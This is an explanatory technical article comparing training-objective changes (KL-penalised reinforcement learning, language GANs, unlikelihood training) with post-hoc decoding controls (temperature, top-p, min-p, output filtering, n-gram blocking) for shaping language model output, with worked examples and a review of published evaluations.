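# Changing a language model's training objective or filtering its output: when each works better

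## Two places to control what a language model writes

A language model is a statistical model of text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large language models, which write by adding one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The output often has properties that developers or readers do not want. It may repeat one phrase over and over, be nearly the same for every user, rely on stock expressions or contain insults.

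Developers can control a property of a language model's text in two places. They can change the training objective, the quantity that training adjusts the model's weights to minimise or maximise, so that the model produces less unwanted text. Or they can leave the weights as they are and use post-hoc control, which means adjusting the sampling settings, penalising certain words, rejecting bad texts, or drawing several texts and keeping the best (re-ranking). Both approaches reshape a probability distribution over texts, so comparing them first requires understanding where that distribution comes from and how a program draws text from it.

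### Learning the probabilities and drawing from them

A language model assigns a probability to a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Training fits these probabilities by maximum likelihood, adjusting the weights to minimise the average of −log p(x) over the training texts x (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

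This loss penalizes a model heavily for giving near-zero probability to a token that a person wrote, but only slightly for giving stray probability to nonsense. If an otherwise perfect model moves 1 percent of its probability to junk tokens at every step, the loss rises by about 0.01 nats per token (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms), which is easy to overlook. Yet a 200-token passage drawn from that model has an 87 percent chance of containing at least one junk token. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, describe this in terms of recall and precision. Training ensures recall, meaning that good texts are probable, but it doesn't ensure precision, meaning that probable texts are good.

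Decoding turns the model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Beam search tracks a fixed number of partial texts, repeatedly extending each one and keeping the results with the highest total probability. In the version that *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) describes, it then returns the text with the best length-adjusted score.

Greedy decoding and beam search both look for the most probable text, which in open-ended writing is usually bad. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Greedy decoding produced repetition in 74 percent of passages and beam search with a width of 16 in 29 percent, compared with 0.28 percent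 for human text. Each repetition made another more probable. Zhang and colleagues had crowdworkers rate sentences from across the whole range of model probability, and found that ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell. Developers of conversational and creative systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026).

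The alternative is to draw each token at random, in proportion to its probability. In the GPT-2 experiment, plain sampling almost never looped, but its output turned into gibberish. Holtzman and colleagues attributed this to the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but collectively drawn quite often. Most sampling settings are ways of handling that tail.

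Temperature, written T, raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution, values above 1 flatten it, and as T approaches zero the procedure becomes greedy decoding. *Truncation* cuts tokens off entirely before the draw:

- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p or nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set grows when many continuations are plausible.
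- Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced min-p, includes an example of how temperature interacts with top-p and min-p. The model has to predict the next word in a sentence about a rainbow resulting from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. At T = 1 it gives "light" a probability of 98.3 percent, "sunlight" 1.3 percent and "water" 0.1 percent. At T = 3 the figures are 34.4, 8.1 and 3.4 percent, and top-p keeps "water" and "moisture" as options. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 sets its threshold at a tenth of the probability of "light", or 3.44 percent, which leaves only "light" and "sunlight".

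Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) observe in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* that nearly every truncation rule in use keeps the K most probable tokens, so the rules differ only in how they choose K. At any given step, the narrower of two rules therefore samples from the wider rule's distribution, restricted to fewer tokens and renormalized. Truncation is in effect a filter on single tokens. It can remove tokens that a human writer would have picked, a criticism made in *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026), whereas temperature alone never removes any.

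Studies disagree on how much the choice of rule matters. Nguyen and colleagues reported large gains for min-p. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the model Mistral 7B scored 18.4 percent with min-p at T = 1.5 and 0.7 percent with top-p. At T = 0.7, though, top-p was slightly ahead. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) re-examined the evidence and found no advantage over the older samplers when each had the same number of settings to try. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) largely reconciles the two results. Of thirteen open models, six lost 17 to 38 points on a multiple-choice exam between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, because their output ran on to the length limit or never stated an answer. Truncation recovered most of that loss in those of the six that La Rosa tested with it. In models whose accuracy held up, no truncation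 rule beat plain sampling at T = 0.7 or 1.0, although with only 50 questions per test, the study could have missed a gain of up to nine points. Default temperatures are typically between 0.6 and 1.0.

Some vendors have withdrawn these settings from some models. OpenRouter, which relays requests to many companies' models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as unsupported for Claude Opus 4.7, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists them as unsupported for Claude 5 Sonnet. In a developers' forum thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user posted an error message indicating that only the default temperature of 1 is allowed. Customers of such models mostly have to apply post-hoc control to the finished text.

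### What an output filter does

An output filter is a rule or classifier that rejects finished or partial text, and the model then usually generates another attempt. A data filter removes unwanted text from the training data. This changes the model's weights, so it counts as a change to training. It can't guarantee anything about a single output, because a model can assemble an insult from words that are harmless separately. An output filter does guarantee that readers never see the text it rejects, so it fails only when its rule or classifier misjudges a text.

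The reference model, meaning the model before any filtering or retraining, gives each text y a probability p(y). The acceptance rate a is the total probability of all the texts that pass the filter. If the program keeps drawing texts until one passes, it returns an acceptable text y with probability p(y)/a and an unacceptable one with probability zero. By the definition of conditional probability, this is the model's own distribution conditioned on acceptance. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, identify this procedure with rejection sampling, a standard statistical technique, and give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise behave as before.

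The number of draws per output averages 1/a, as Dai and Du (2026) note in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*. At a = 1/4 the average is four draws, but 5.6 percent of the time ten draws yield nothing. The average also depends on the prompt. If half of all prompts have an acceptance rate of 1 and the other half a rate of 0.1, the average is 5.5 draws per output, although dividing 1 by the mean rate of 0.55 gives fewer than two.

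Dividing by a doesn't change the relative odds of the accepted texts. If one accepted text was ninety times as likely as another before filtering, it is still ninety times as likely afterwards. A text with probability zero stays at zero however many samples the program draws, and in practice a probability of one in a billion is hardly better. Filtering is therefore limited by coverage, which is how much probability the reference model gives to the desired outputs.

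Filtering token by token takes less computation than filtering whole texts, but it samples from a different distribution. Suppose a text is equally likely to begin with A or B, and 90 percent of the continuations of A are acceptable but only 10 percent of those of B. A filter on whole texts returns texts beginning with A nine times in ten and needs an average of two draws per output. Blocking bad continuations token by token needs only one draw, but half the outputs begin with B. To reproduce the nine-to-one split, a token-level method needs the probability, at every token, that the rest of the text will pass. Dai and Du write this as a correction factor on each token's probability. Computing the factor exactly is intractable, so practical methods train a predictor to approximate it.

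### The same target, by training or by sampling

A filter accepts or rejects an output, whereas a reward model represents graded preferences by giving each output y a score, r(y). Developers usually train the reward model on human comparisons between pairs of answers. Training a language model only to maximise expected reward is a mistake because, as Korbak and colleagues show, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or texts if several tie. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

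The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Training then looks for the distribution q that maximises

E_q[r(y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p).

The first term is the average reward of texts drawn from q. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far q has moved from p, and β sets the price of moving. The solution is the reward-tilted distribution

p*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ p*). Only the second part depends on q, and it is largest when q equals p*.

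When β is large, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty hardly changes the reference model. If the reward is 1 for acceptable texts and 0 for all others, the tilted distribution approaches p(y)/a on the acceptable texts as β approaches zero. An output filter that redraws rejected texts produces the same distribution.

Sampling can also target the graded version. If r_max is an upper bound on the reward, a program can accept each draw with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), and the accepted texts follow p* exactly. An approximate method that takes less computation draws a batch of candidates and picks one at random with weights exp(r(y)/β). Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) do this in *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization*, using a score built from measures such as repetition and coherence and fitted so that the measures' averages match those of human text. Best-of-n is similar,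 but it always returns the candidate with the highest reward-model score.

Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish choosing a target distribution from choosing how to reach it. The two are easy to confuse. If filtered text is monotonous, for example, the cause may be the target rather than the filtering, in which case training the model towards the same target would also produce monotonous text.

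The approaches fall short in different ways. Training uses computation once to get a result that would otherwise need extra computation at every use. The simplest method is to collect outputs that passed the filter and train the model on them by maximum likelihood, but prompts with no passing outputs then contribute no examples. Dai and Du point out that with this method, a network that cannot match the target exactly tends to spread probability over all the acceptable answers and put some on bad ones. Reinforcement learning instead tends to avoid bad answers but may lose some of the good ones.

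Ji and colleagues raise another objection to adding extra terms to the maximum-likelihood loss. The model continues text that people wrote during training but continues its own text in use, so a property that the loss enforces in training may not hold in use. Sampling avoids these fitting problems, but it needs more draws whenever the target is far from the reference model. Both training and sampling give worse results when the reward model is inaccurate.

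### A prompt with ten answers

Suppose a prompt has ten valid answers. The model gives one of them probability 0.90, each of the other nine 0.01, and invalid text the remaining 0.01.

Filtering out the invalid text takes almost no extra computation, since a = 0.99 and each output takes 1.01 draws on average. It doesn't make the outputs more varied, and the common answer's share rises from 90 to 91 percent.

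Suppose someone wants to collect all ten answers. While all nine rare ones are missing, each draw has a 0.09 probability of producing one, so the first takes an average of 1/0.09 draws. The second takes another 1/0.08, and so on up to 1/0.01 for the last. Collecting all nine takes about 283 draws on average, and the common answer will almost certainly appear along the way. With a model trained to give all ten answers equally often, collecting them takes an average of 10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 29 draws.

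This tenfold saving comes from training on an objective that rewards rarity as well as validity. Training with a KL penalty and a reward for validity alone would not produce it, because the optimum of that objective is p*, under which the common answer is still ninety times as likely as each rare one.

Sampling can also produce the even distribution. A program that knows the model's probabilities can keep every rare answer it draws and keep the common answer only one time in ninety. Its outputs are then perfectly even, and each takes ten draws on average.

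Raising the temperature is a compromise because it makes the valid answers more varied but also produces more invalid ones. The size of the effect depends on how the invalid text is made up. This example assumes 1,000 different invalid strings with probability 0.00001 each, and a temperature that acts on whole answers. At T = 2, the common answer falls to 51 percent of the valid ones. But a higher temperature increases the probability of the rarest strings by the largest factor, so the filter, which previously had little to reject, now has to reject 63 percent of draws.

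| Method | Share of the common answer | Entropy (nats) | Draws per valid output | Draws to collect all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | 91% | 0.50 | 1.01 | 283 |
| Temperature 2, then output filter | 51% | 1.76 | 2.7 | 142 |
| Rejection down to an even spread | 10% | 2.30 | 10 | 293 |
| Model trained to spread evenly | 10% | 2.30 | 1 | 29 |

Entropy, in the third column, is the average of −log p(y) over the outputs and a common measure of variety. It is zero when every output is the same and log 10, or 2.30 nats, when ten answers are equally likely. For someone who only wants to collect the answers, using rejection to even out their probabilities is wasteful because it discards draws and ends up slightly slower than the plain filter.

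### Better on which measure?

One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure compared, including resource use, and better on at least one. The evenly trained model is best or tied for best in every column of the table. The table doesn't establish whether it dominates, because it leaves out the resources used for training.

Often neither of two methods dominates the other, and each setting does better on one measure and worse on another. The frontier is the set of results that no other available setting dominates. Researchers usually draw it as a curve of quality against diversity. Lowering the temperature moves a model along such a curve, while a real improvement shifts the curve outwards or adds a point beyond it. For example, *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) reports that combinations of decoding rules can reach non-dominated points.

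Zhang and colleagues made this comparison explicit by scoring a decoder as its average human rating plus λ times its entropy, where λ reflects how much variety matters for the task and is low for translation and high for storytelling. They tested twenty settings of four decoding methods on GPT-2, using more than 38,000 paired ratings. Temperature, top-k and top-p sampling gave text of similar quality at equal entropy over most of the range. They differed only at low entropy, where top-p was best, followed by top-k and then temperature. Comparing the methods at only one setting each could have produced almost any ranking.

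Quality has no single measure. Researchers can use accuracy when a task has a checkable answer. For open-ended text, they rely on human ratings, reward models or other language models acting as judges. Human ratings are noisy even when collected with care. When Zhang and colleagues had five people rate the same samples, the agreement score was only 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another option is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, but lower perplexity does not always mean better generated text. In the experiment by Holtzman and colleagues, human passages had a perplexity of 12.4 under GPT-2 Large and greedy output had 1.5, a sign that the greedy output was far too predictable.

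Diversity measures differ in what they count as different. The distinct-n score divides the number of different n-grams (runs of n tokens) by the total number, so it measures only differences in wording. Self-BLEU measures how much each output overlaps with the others, and a lower score means more varied outputs. Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are. All three can rate ten paraphrases of one idea as diverse. Semantic measures are meant to correct for that. Some turn each text into a vector that represents its meaning and average the distances between vectors, while others group outputs that mean the same thing and count the groups.

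Repetition is separate because it occurs within a single text. A model can give every user the same answer without repeating a phrase in it, or loop differently each time. The loop count of Holtzman and colleagues is one measure of repetition. Others, such as seq-rep-4, give the share of a text's n-grams that have already occurred in it.

When methods are compared on several measures, one rarely wins on all of them. In the same GPT-2 results, top-p at 0.95 had the best score on a combined test of human judgement and statistical fit, 0.97 against 0.94 for top-k with k = 640. But top-k looped less often, in 0.28 percent of passages against 0.36 percent for top-p.

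Small differences also take many samples to confirm. Khanbayov and Kurban compared eight pairs of sampler settings and found accuracy gaps of less than two and a half points, even though the paired texts nearly always diverged somewhere. They estimate that confirming a one-point difference takes 8 to 32 samples per question on three common benchmarks, and about 210 on AIME 2025, a short mathematics competition.

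### When training pays for itself

The two approaches should also be compared by how much computation they use. An output filter needs no setup beyond the classifier, but if a fraction a of the model's outputs pass, each accepted output takes 1/a − 1 extra draws on average. Training takes a large amount of computation once. If that amount equals C draws, and the trained model's outputs always pass, training uses less computation overall once the system has produced more than C / (1/a − 1) outputs.

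With an acceptance rate of a = 1/4, the filter needs an average of three extra draws per output. Training that takes as much compute as three million draws therefore breaks even after one million outputs. At a = 0.99, as with the invalid text in the ten-answer example, the same training would break even after 297 million outputs, and at a = 0.01 after about 30,000.

The formula favors training by assuming that every output from the trained model will pass. If only half pass, the filter has to stay in place and the saving per accepted output shrinks from three draws to two, which raises the break-even point to 1.5 million outputs. The formula also leaves out any loss of quality that training may cause elsewhere. It favors filtering, however, by leaving out the computation needed to run the classifier on every draw. Filtering need not take four times as long even if it uses four times the computation,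 because a program can make its draws in parallel.

The choice also depends on how long the rule will last. Dai and Du note that methods applied at the time of use can adapt to a new verifier without retraining the generator. If a developer revises the definition of unacceptable text every 500,000 outputs and retrains each time, each retraining uses three million draws but saves only 1.5 million before the next revision, so filtering takes fewer draws overall.

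## Adversarial training against a temperature setting

In the late 2010s, researchers tried to improve generated text by replacing maximum likelihood with adversarial training. They wanted to avoid *exposure bias*, the mismatch between training, where a model continues text written by people, and use, where it continues its own. Many researchers suspected that this mismatch was the main cause of incoherent output, because an early mistake can lead a model into contexts unlike any it was trained on. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) avoid the mismatch because the model learns from its own samples.

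### How adversarial training works on text

A GAN has two networks. The generator G writes texts, and the discriminator D estimates the probability D(x) that a text x is real rather than generated. Training alternates between the two on the objective

min_G max_D E_real[log D(x)] + E_G[log(1 − D(x))].

Discriminator updates raise this quantity by separating real texts from generated ones, while generator updates lower it by making generated texts harder to recognise.

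With images, a training program can calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the discriminator's output, and adjust the generator accordingly. This doesn't work for text because each sampled token is a discrete choice. SeqGAN (2017) used reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's output as the reward. Because the discriminator scored only whole sentences, SeqGAN completed each partial sentence several times at random and used the average reward to score the latest token.

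Training on reward alone, without a KL penalty, pushes a model towards the highest-scoring text. A discriminator that stayed optimal as the generator changed would prevent this. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_G(x)), which gives a low score to any sentence the generator overuses. In practice, GANs often produce only a few kinds of output, a failure called mode collapse.

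### Why the GANs seemed to win

The SeqGAN paper used two tests, neither of which could detect mode collapse. The first used artificial sequences from a small random network, the oracle, which gives the exact probability of any sequence. A model's score was the average of −log p over its samples, where p is the oracle's probability for each sample, so lower was better. The second test was BLEU, which measures how many of the n-grams in generated text also occur in a collection of real text, so a model that repeated one good sentence would get a perfect score.

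On the oracle test, where lower scores are better, a model trained by maximum likelihood scored 9.40. Four adversarial methods did better, with SeqGAN scoring 8.74, RankGAN 8.25, LeakGAN 7.04 and a method based on inverse reinforcement learning 6.91. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) reports that lowering the temperature of the maximum-likelihood model to 0.4 brought its score to 5.50, better than all four. At a temperature of 0.001 it scored 4.58, but it produced the same sequence every time.

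A quality score at a single temperature setting therefore doesn't show whether a model writes better or has only become less diverse. The GANs had become less diverse. Caccia and colleagues tracked a generator through training and found that its entropy fell sharply as soon as the adversarial updates began.

Adding a diversity score helps, but often leaves the comparison undecided. These are results on a collection of news sentences, where higher BLEU means better quality and lower Self-BLEU means more variety:

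| Text | BLEU-5 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| MaliGAN | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| RankGAN | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Maximum likelihood, T = 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

Maximum likelihood beats LeakGAN and TextGAN on both quality and variety. SeqGAN, MaliGAN and RankGAN produce more varied text than maximum likelihood but score much worse on quality, so the table alone doesn't show which approach is better.

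### The temperature sweep

Caccia and colleagues compared the models by sampling from each at a range of temperatures, which gives a curve of quality against diversity for each model rather than a single point. If one model's curve is better everywhere, that model can produce higher-quality text at any level of diversity, given the right temperature.

They also built their own GAN from the improvements in several earlier papers and picked its configuration from 300 trials. The maximum-likelihood model got a sixth as many trials but still had the better curve throughout, on both the oracle's sequences and news text. On news text, this was true for BLEU and Self-BLEU and for a second pair of measures based on language models. Cooperative training, a related method that doesn't use reinforcement learning, matched maximum likelihood on the oracle's sequences but did worse on news text. The best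 GANs had the smallest learning rates and a long period of maximum-likelihood training beforehand, so adversarial training had probably changed them the least.

The GANs therefore produced worse and less diverse text, and took more computation. Caccia and colleagues also trained a discriminator on the samples of a fixed generator and used it as an output filter, rejecting the sentences it rated as fake, but this barely moved the results along the quality-diversity curve. Among 30 GANs that differed only in training temperature, those trained at higher temperatures adapted to them and produced less diverse text when used normally.

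The result depends partly on the measures. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) describes a later system, ScratchGAN, that did slightly better than maximum likelihood across temperatures on a semantic measure that compares sentence vectors, but on the language-model measures, the maximum-likelihood samples appeared more diverse. BLEU is also a poor guide to quality. When Caccia and colleagues tuned the maximum-likelihood model to match the BLEU score of real news, its sentences often made little sense. Its samples were consistently good only at a temperature where their BLEU-5 score was twice that of the real text.

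### The likelihood trap

Lower temperatures favour more probable text, but quality does not keep rising as the temperature falls. Human ratings dropped for sentences with log probabilities above about −58, a decline Zhang and colleagues named the *likelihood trap*. For one prompt about a company's phone menu, a continuation with log probability −229 was nonsense, one at −86 was reasonable, and one at −23 mostly repeated the prompt.

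They then designed a decoder to exploit the rising part of the curve. Ordinary temperature sampling adjusts the probabilities of one token at a time, which differs from adjusting the probabilities of whole texts. Suppose A and B are equally likely first tokens. A leads to two texts with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4, and B leads to two with probabilities of 0.25 each. At T = 0.5, the token-level method still picks A half the time. Squaring the probabilities of the four whole texts and rescaling them gives A a 58 percent share, because A leads to the most probable text.

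The decoder, *selective sampling*, draws whole texts and rejects any above the −58 cutoff. It accepts the rest with a probability proportional to p(x)^(1/T − 1), which reproduces the whole-text temperature exactly below the cutoff. Human raters still preferred all the other decoders at equal entropy, probably partly because the cutoff was the same for all prompts. It removed almost nothing for some prompts, but for others it removed nearly half the samples and left the worse ones.

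Caccia and colleagues had tried a similar filter, which kept only sentences to which the generator assigned high probability, and reached the opposite conclusion. Their filter gave a slightly better trade-off than temperature, though the number of draws it needed grew exponentially as the threshold rose. But they measured quality with a language model's score, which may reward the predictable text that Zhang's raters disliked. Because that score resembles the filter's own criterion, it is weak evidence that the filter works.

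### The dispute over min-p

New decoding methods can also look better than they are when researchers compare them at poorly chosen settings. Researchers had such a dispute in 2025 over the evidence for min-p, which cuts off tokens far less probable than the top one. Nguyen and colleagues had 54 people rate stories by Llama 3 70B, at three temperatures and with a strict and a loose threshold for each sampler. They concluded that min-p beat top-p in all settings.

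In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Rylan Schaeffer and two Stanford colleagues reanalysed the ratings, including the third that the original paper had omitted, which were for plain sampling with no cutoff. On the min-p researchers' advice, they focused on the loose thresholds, and they ran twelve tests of whether min-p beat plain sampling or top-p. Five were significant at the 5 percent level. Only one, which compared min-p with plain sampling on quality at T = 3, remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

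The original conclusion came from one test that pooled every setting, including the strict top-p setting of 0.1, which leaves very few tokens to choose from. At T = 1, raters gave stories from that setting 2.40 out of 10 for diversity, compared with 5.83 for min-p at its strict setting of 0.2. The pooled test therefore counted a badly chosen setting against top-p as a method.

In a separate test with a language model as judge, the researchers also tuned min-p more, trying about twice as many settings for it as for top-p and ten times as many as for plain sampling. The paper reported win rates against plain sampling at T = 1. It gave the higher of two scores for min-p, 52.01 percent rather than 50.14, and the lower of two for top-p, 50.07 rather than 50.43.

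Those scores had margins of error of about 3.7 points. With independent errors of that size, the best of ten equally good settings would look 2.9 points better than it is, on average. Min-p's highest win rate was 56.5 percent, at T = 1.5. Another run listed for the same setting, with a different random seed, gave 52.9 percent.

Schaeffer and colleagues ran 18 models on the GSM8K mathematics problems at 31 temperatures, with six thresholds for each truncation method. To give every sampler the same chance, they picked N of its settings at random and recorded the best score, repeating this 150 times for each N from 1 to 100. They report that the sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p was better for the other three. After the min-p researchers objected to the prompt format, min-p came out ahead on two Gemma 2 models in a rerun.

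This sweep measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether min-p gives more variety at the same accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues tested that with 20 settings each of min-p and top-p on Mistral 7B, and found that min-p gave the better trade-off between accuracy and variety. That is probably the best evidence for min-p, although they used only one model and measured variety only among correct answers.

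Nguyen and colleagues stood by their claim in a later version of their paper and added a second human study. They explained that the software in the first study had applied temperature after truncation. In the rainbow example, where "light" has a probability of 98.3 percent at T = 1, truncating first with either top-p at 0.9 or min-p at 0.1 leaves only "light", so temperature has no effect. The second study applied temperature first. This change can't fully explain the new results, because plain sampling involves no truncation, yet its quality score at T = 3 fell from about 6.8 in the first study to 1.0 in the second. The second study also used different stories, raters and instructions.

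Min-p held up much better at high temperatures in the second study. At T = 3, min-p with a threshold of 0.1 scored 5.80 for quality, while top-p at 0.9 scored 1.23. But users can choose a lower temperature. At T = 2, with the same settings, min-p scored 7.50 for quality and 7.10 for diversity, while top-p scored 7.37 and 6.97. The study scored plain sampling at T = 1 twice and got quality scores 0.23 apart, so min-p's lead of 0.13 on each measure is smaller than the noise. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that lower temperatures may achieve better scores than min-p does at high ones.

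The paper reports a diversity score of 7.80, the highest in the study, for min-p at 0.05 and T = 2. That score would extend the frontier, but according to *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, the published data give 5.80, in which case several other settings dominate this one.

Later researchers have continued to treat min-p as the baseline to improve on. *Top-H Decoding*, for example, reports a gain over min-p of 25.63 percent on creative writing in its most favourable comparison.

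### What a fair comparison must hold equal

To find out whether a new objective or decoder is better, researchers need to compare it with the alternative at several matched levels of diversity. The model, the prompts, and the order in which temperature and truncation are applied should be the same unless they are being tested. Researchers should try the same number of settings for each method. They should choose the best setting on one set of prompts and report its score on another, because a setting can score well on the first set by chance. They should also compare computation, because a filter that needs hundreds of samples may improve quality at a given level of diversity but take more computation than most users would accept.

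Comparing at equal diversity can also confirm that an improvement is real. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (Buzzard, 2025) studied models that refine a whole text in steps and have no natural temperature setting. Forcing the intermediate results onto the nearest actual words raised BLEU-4 on a paraphrasing task from 30.8 to 34.2 but also raised Self-BLEU-4 from 59.5 to 81.8, so the gain might have come entirely from lost diversity. Buzzard then chose at random among nearby words, which restored diversity by adjustable amounts. Quality was still higher than the original method's at the same diversity.

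With more than two measures, researchers also have to decide how to combine them. *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation* (2024) compares three ways of doing this for decoding methods. The first averages the measures into a single score, Q\*Text. The second uses an extended Bradley–Terry model to estimate a worth w for each method from pairwise comparisons. Leaving ties aside, method i beats method j with probability w_i / (w_i + w_j). Both approaches produce a complete ranking, even when one decoding method is more coherent and another more varied. The third uses partial orders, which can leave two such methods unranked relative to each other, so it suits a comparison between training and filtering when each does better on some measures.

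## Unlikelihood training against n-gram blocking and nucleus sampling

Adversarial training replaced the maximum-likelihood loss altogether. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues at New York University and Facebook tried a smaller change in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (2019). They kept that loss but added a penalty for tokens the model should not produce, especially repeated ones. They called changes to decoding "band-aid solutions" because these leave the model's faulty probabilities unchanged.

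### How repetitive greedy text is

They measured repetition with seq-rep-4, whose formula is

seq-rep-4 = 1 − (number of different 4-grams) / (total number of 4-grams).

A 100-word passage contains 97 4-grams. If the passage is one ten-word sentence repeated ten times, only ten of the 4-grams are distinct and the score is 0.90.

Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer model on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. It then continued 50-word excerpts from unseen articles for another 100 words. With greedy decoding, seq-rep-4, the share of four-word sequences that repeat an earlier one, averaged 0.442, compared with 0.006 for the human text. In one passage, the model listed several languages and then wrote "Portuguese" over and over.

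The model predicted repeated words too often even when its input was text written by people. Its top prediction for the next word had already appeared in the previous 128 words 63 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the word that actually came next. Exposure bias can't fully explain the repetition, because the input in this test contained none of the model's own mistakes.

### The unlikelihood loss

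Ordinary training minimises −log p(x), where x is the actual next token. For an unwanted token c, the unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − p(c)). Since 1 − p(c) is the probability that the next token is anything except c, this is the maximum-likelihood loss for the event "not c". The loss is 0.01 when p(c) is 0.01, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.99.

The token-level version adds this penalty to the ordinary loss at every position t:

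L_t = −log p(x_t) − α · Σ log(1 − p(c)).

The sum runs over every token c that has already appeared in the passage, except the actual next token x_t. This exception lets the model learn the repetitions that people write. The number α sets the strength of the penalty. Frequent words such as "the" nearly always appear earlier in a passage, so the penalty also discourages their overuse.

The effect on other tokens follows from the gradient. A model gives each token a raw score, then exponentiates the scores and rescales them to get probabilities. The derivative of log p(x_t) with respect to the score of token i is 1 − p_i if i is the actual next token and −p_i otherwise. For log(1 − p_c), the derivative is −p_c if i is the penalised token and p_c · p_i / (1 − p_c) otherwise. With one penalised token, a training step therefore moves the scores in proportion to

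- 1 − m · p(x_t) for the actual next token,
- −(1 + α) · p_c for the penalised token,
- −m · p_i for any other token,

where m = 1 − α · p_c / (1 − p_c).

Suppose that, after a run of "Portuguese", the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to another "Portuguese", 0.2 to the actual next word, "and", and 0.1 to each of two unrelated words. With α = 1, m is −0.5.

| Word | Probability | Change in score, ordinary loss | Change in score, with the penalty |
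|---|---|---|---|
| "Portuguese" | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| "and" | 0.2 | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| Each unrelated word | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.05 |

If the step is a tenth of these amounts, the probability of each unrelated word rises from 10 to 10.5 percent. If "Portuguese" and "and" swap probabilities, m becomes 0.75 and the same step lowers the probability of each unrelated word from 10 to 9.7 percent.

The scores of unrelated words rise when p_c, the penalised word's probability, is above 1/(1 + α), which is one half for α = 1. Their probabilities can start rising at a lower p_c, because a word's probability depends on its score relative to the others, and the penalised word's score is falling.

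The token-level penalty applies only to contexts that people wrote. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a sequence-level version, in which the model continues an excerpt greedily and a program marks each generated token that belongs to a repeated n-gram. Training then applies the loss −log(1 − p) to each marked token, where p is the probability the model assigns to it. About half the updates used this loss, and the rest used the original training loss. This stage took 1,500 updates, compared with up to 150,000 for the original training.

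### Results on Wikipedia text

The table gives the results on the test articles. Beam search tracked ten partial texts at a time.

| Training | Decoding | seq-rep-4 | Different words used | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Greedy | 0.442 | 10,800 | 25.64 |
| Maximum likelihood | Beam | 0.523 | 9,500 | 25.64 |
| Token-level penalty | Greedy | 0.283 | 13,200 | 26.91 |
| Token-level penalty | Beam | 0.336 | 11,700 | 26.91 |
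| Sequence-level penalty | Greedy | 0.137 | 13,100 | 25.42 |
| Sequence-level penalty | Beam | 0.019 | 18,300 | 25.42 |
| Both penalties | Greedy | 0.058 | 15,400 | 26.72 |
| Both penalties | Beam | 0.013 | 19,100 | 26.72 |
| Human text | | 0.006 | 19,800 | |

The token-level penalty removed about a third of the repetition. The sequence-level penalty removed far more and slightly improved perplexity. It also made beam search less repetitive than greedy decoding, whereas beam search was more repetitive under maximum likelihood training.

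The method also worked on GPT-2 Medium, where sequence-level fine-tuning reduced seq-rep-4 from 0.506 to 0.042. Perplexity improved from 20.75 to 18.49, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same articles lowered it to 15.82, so the model trained with the penalty was 2.7 points worse.

The penalty reduced repetition even when it was applied to random tokens. On the validation articles, penalising a random tenth of the generated tokens reduced seq-rep-4 from 0.429 to 0.253, while targeting repeated n-grams reduced it to 0.130. The random penalties probably often fell on repeated text, since so much of the greedy output was repetition.

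### What human judges preferred

N-gram blocking is a decoding rule that prevents repetition without any training. Before adding a token, the program checks whether it would complete an n-gram already in the text, and if so sets the token's probability to zero. Blocking repeated 4-grams makes seq-rep-4 exactly zero and takes almost no computation. But it also removes legitimate repetition, such as a long name used twice. The human passages in this experiment averaged just over one repeated 4-gram for every two passages. The rule also doesn't prevent the model from repeating an idea in slightly different words.

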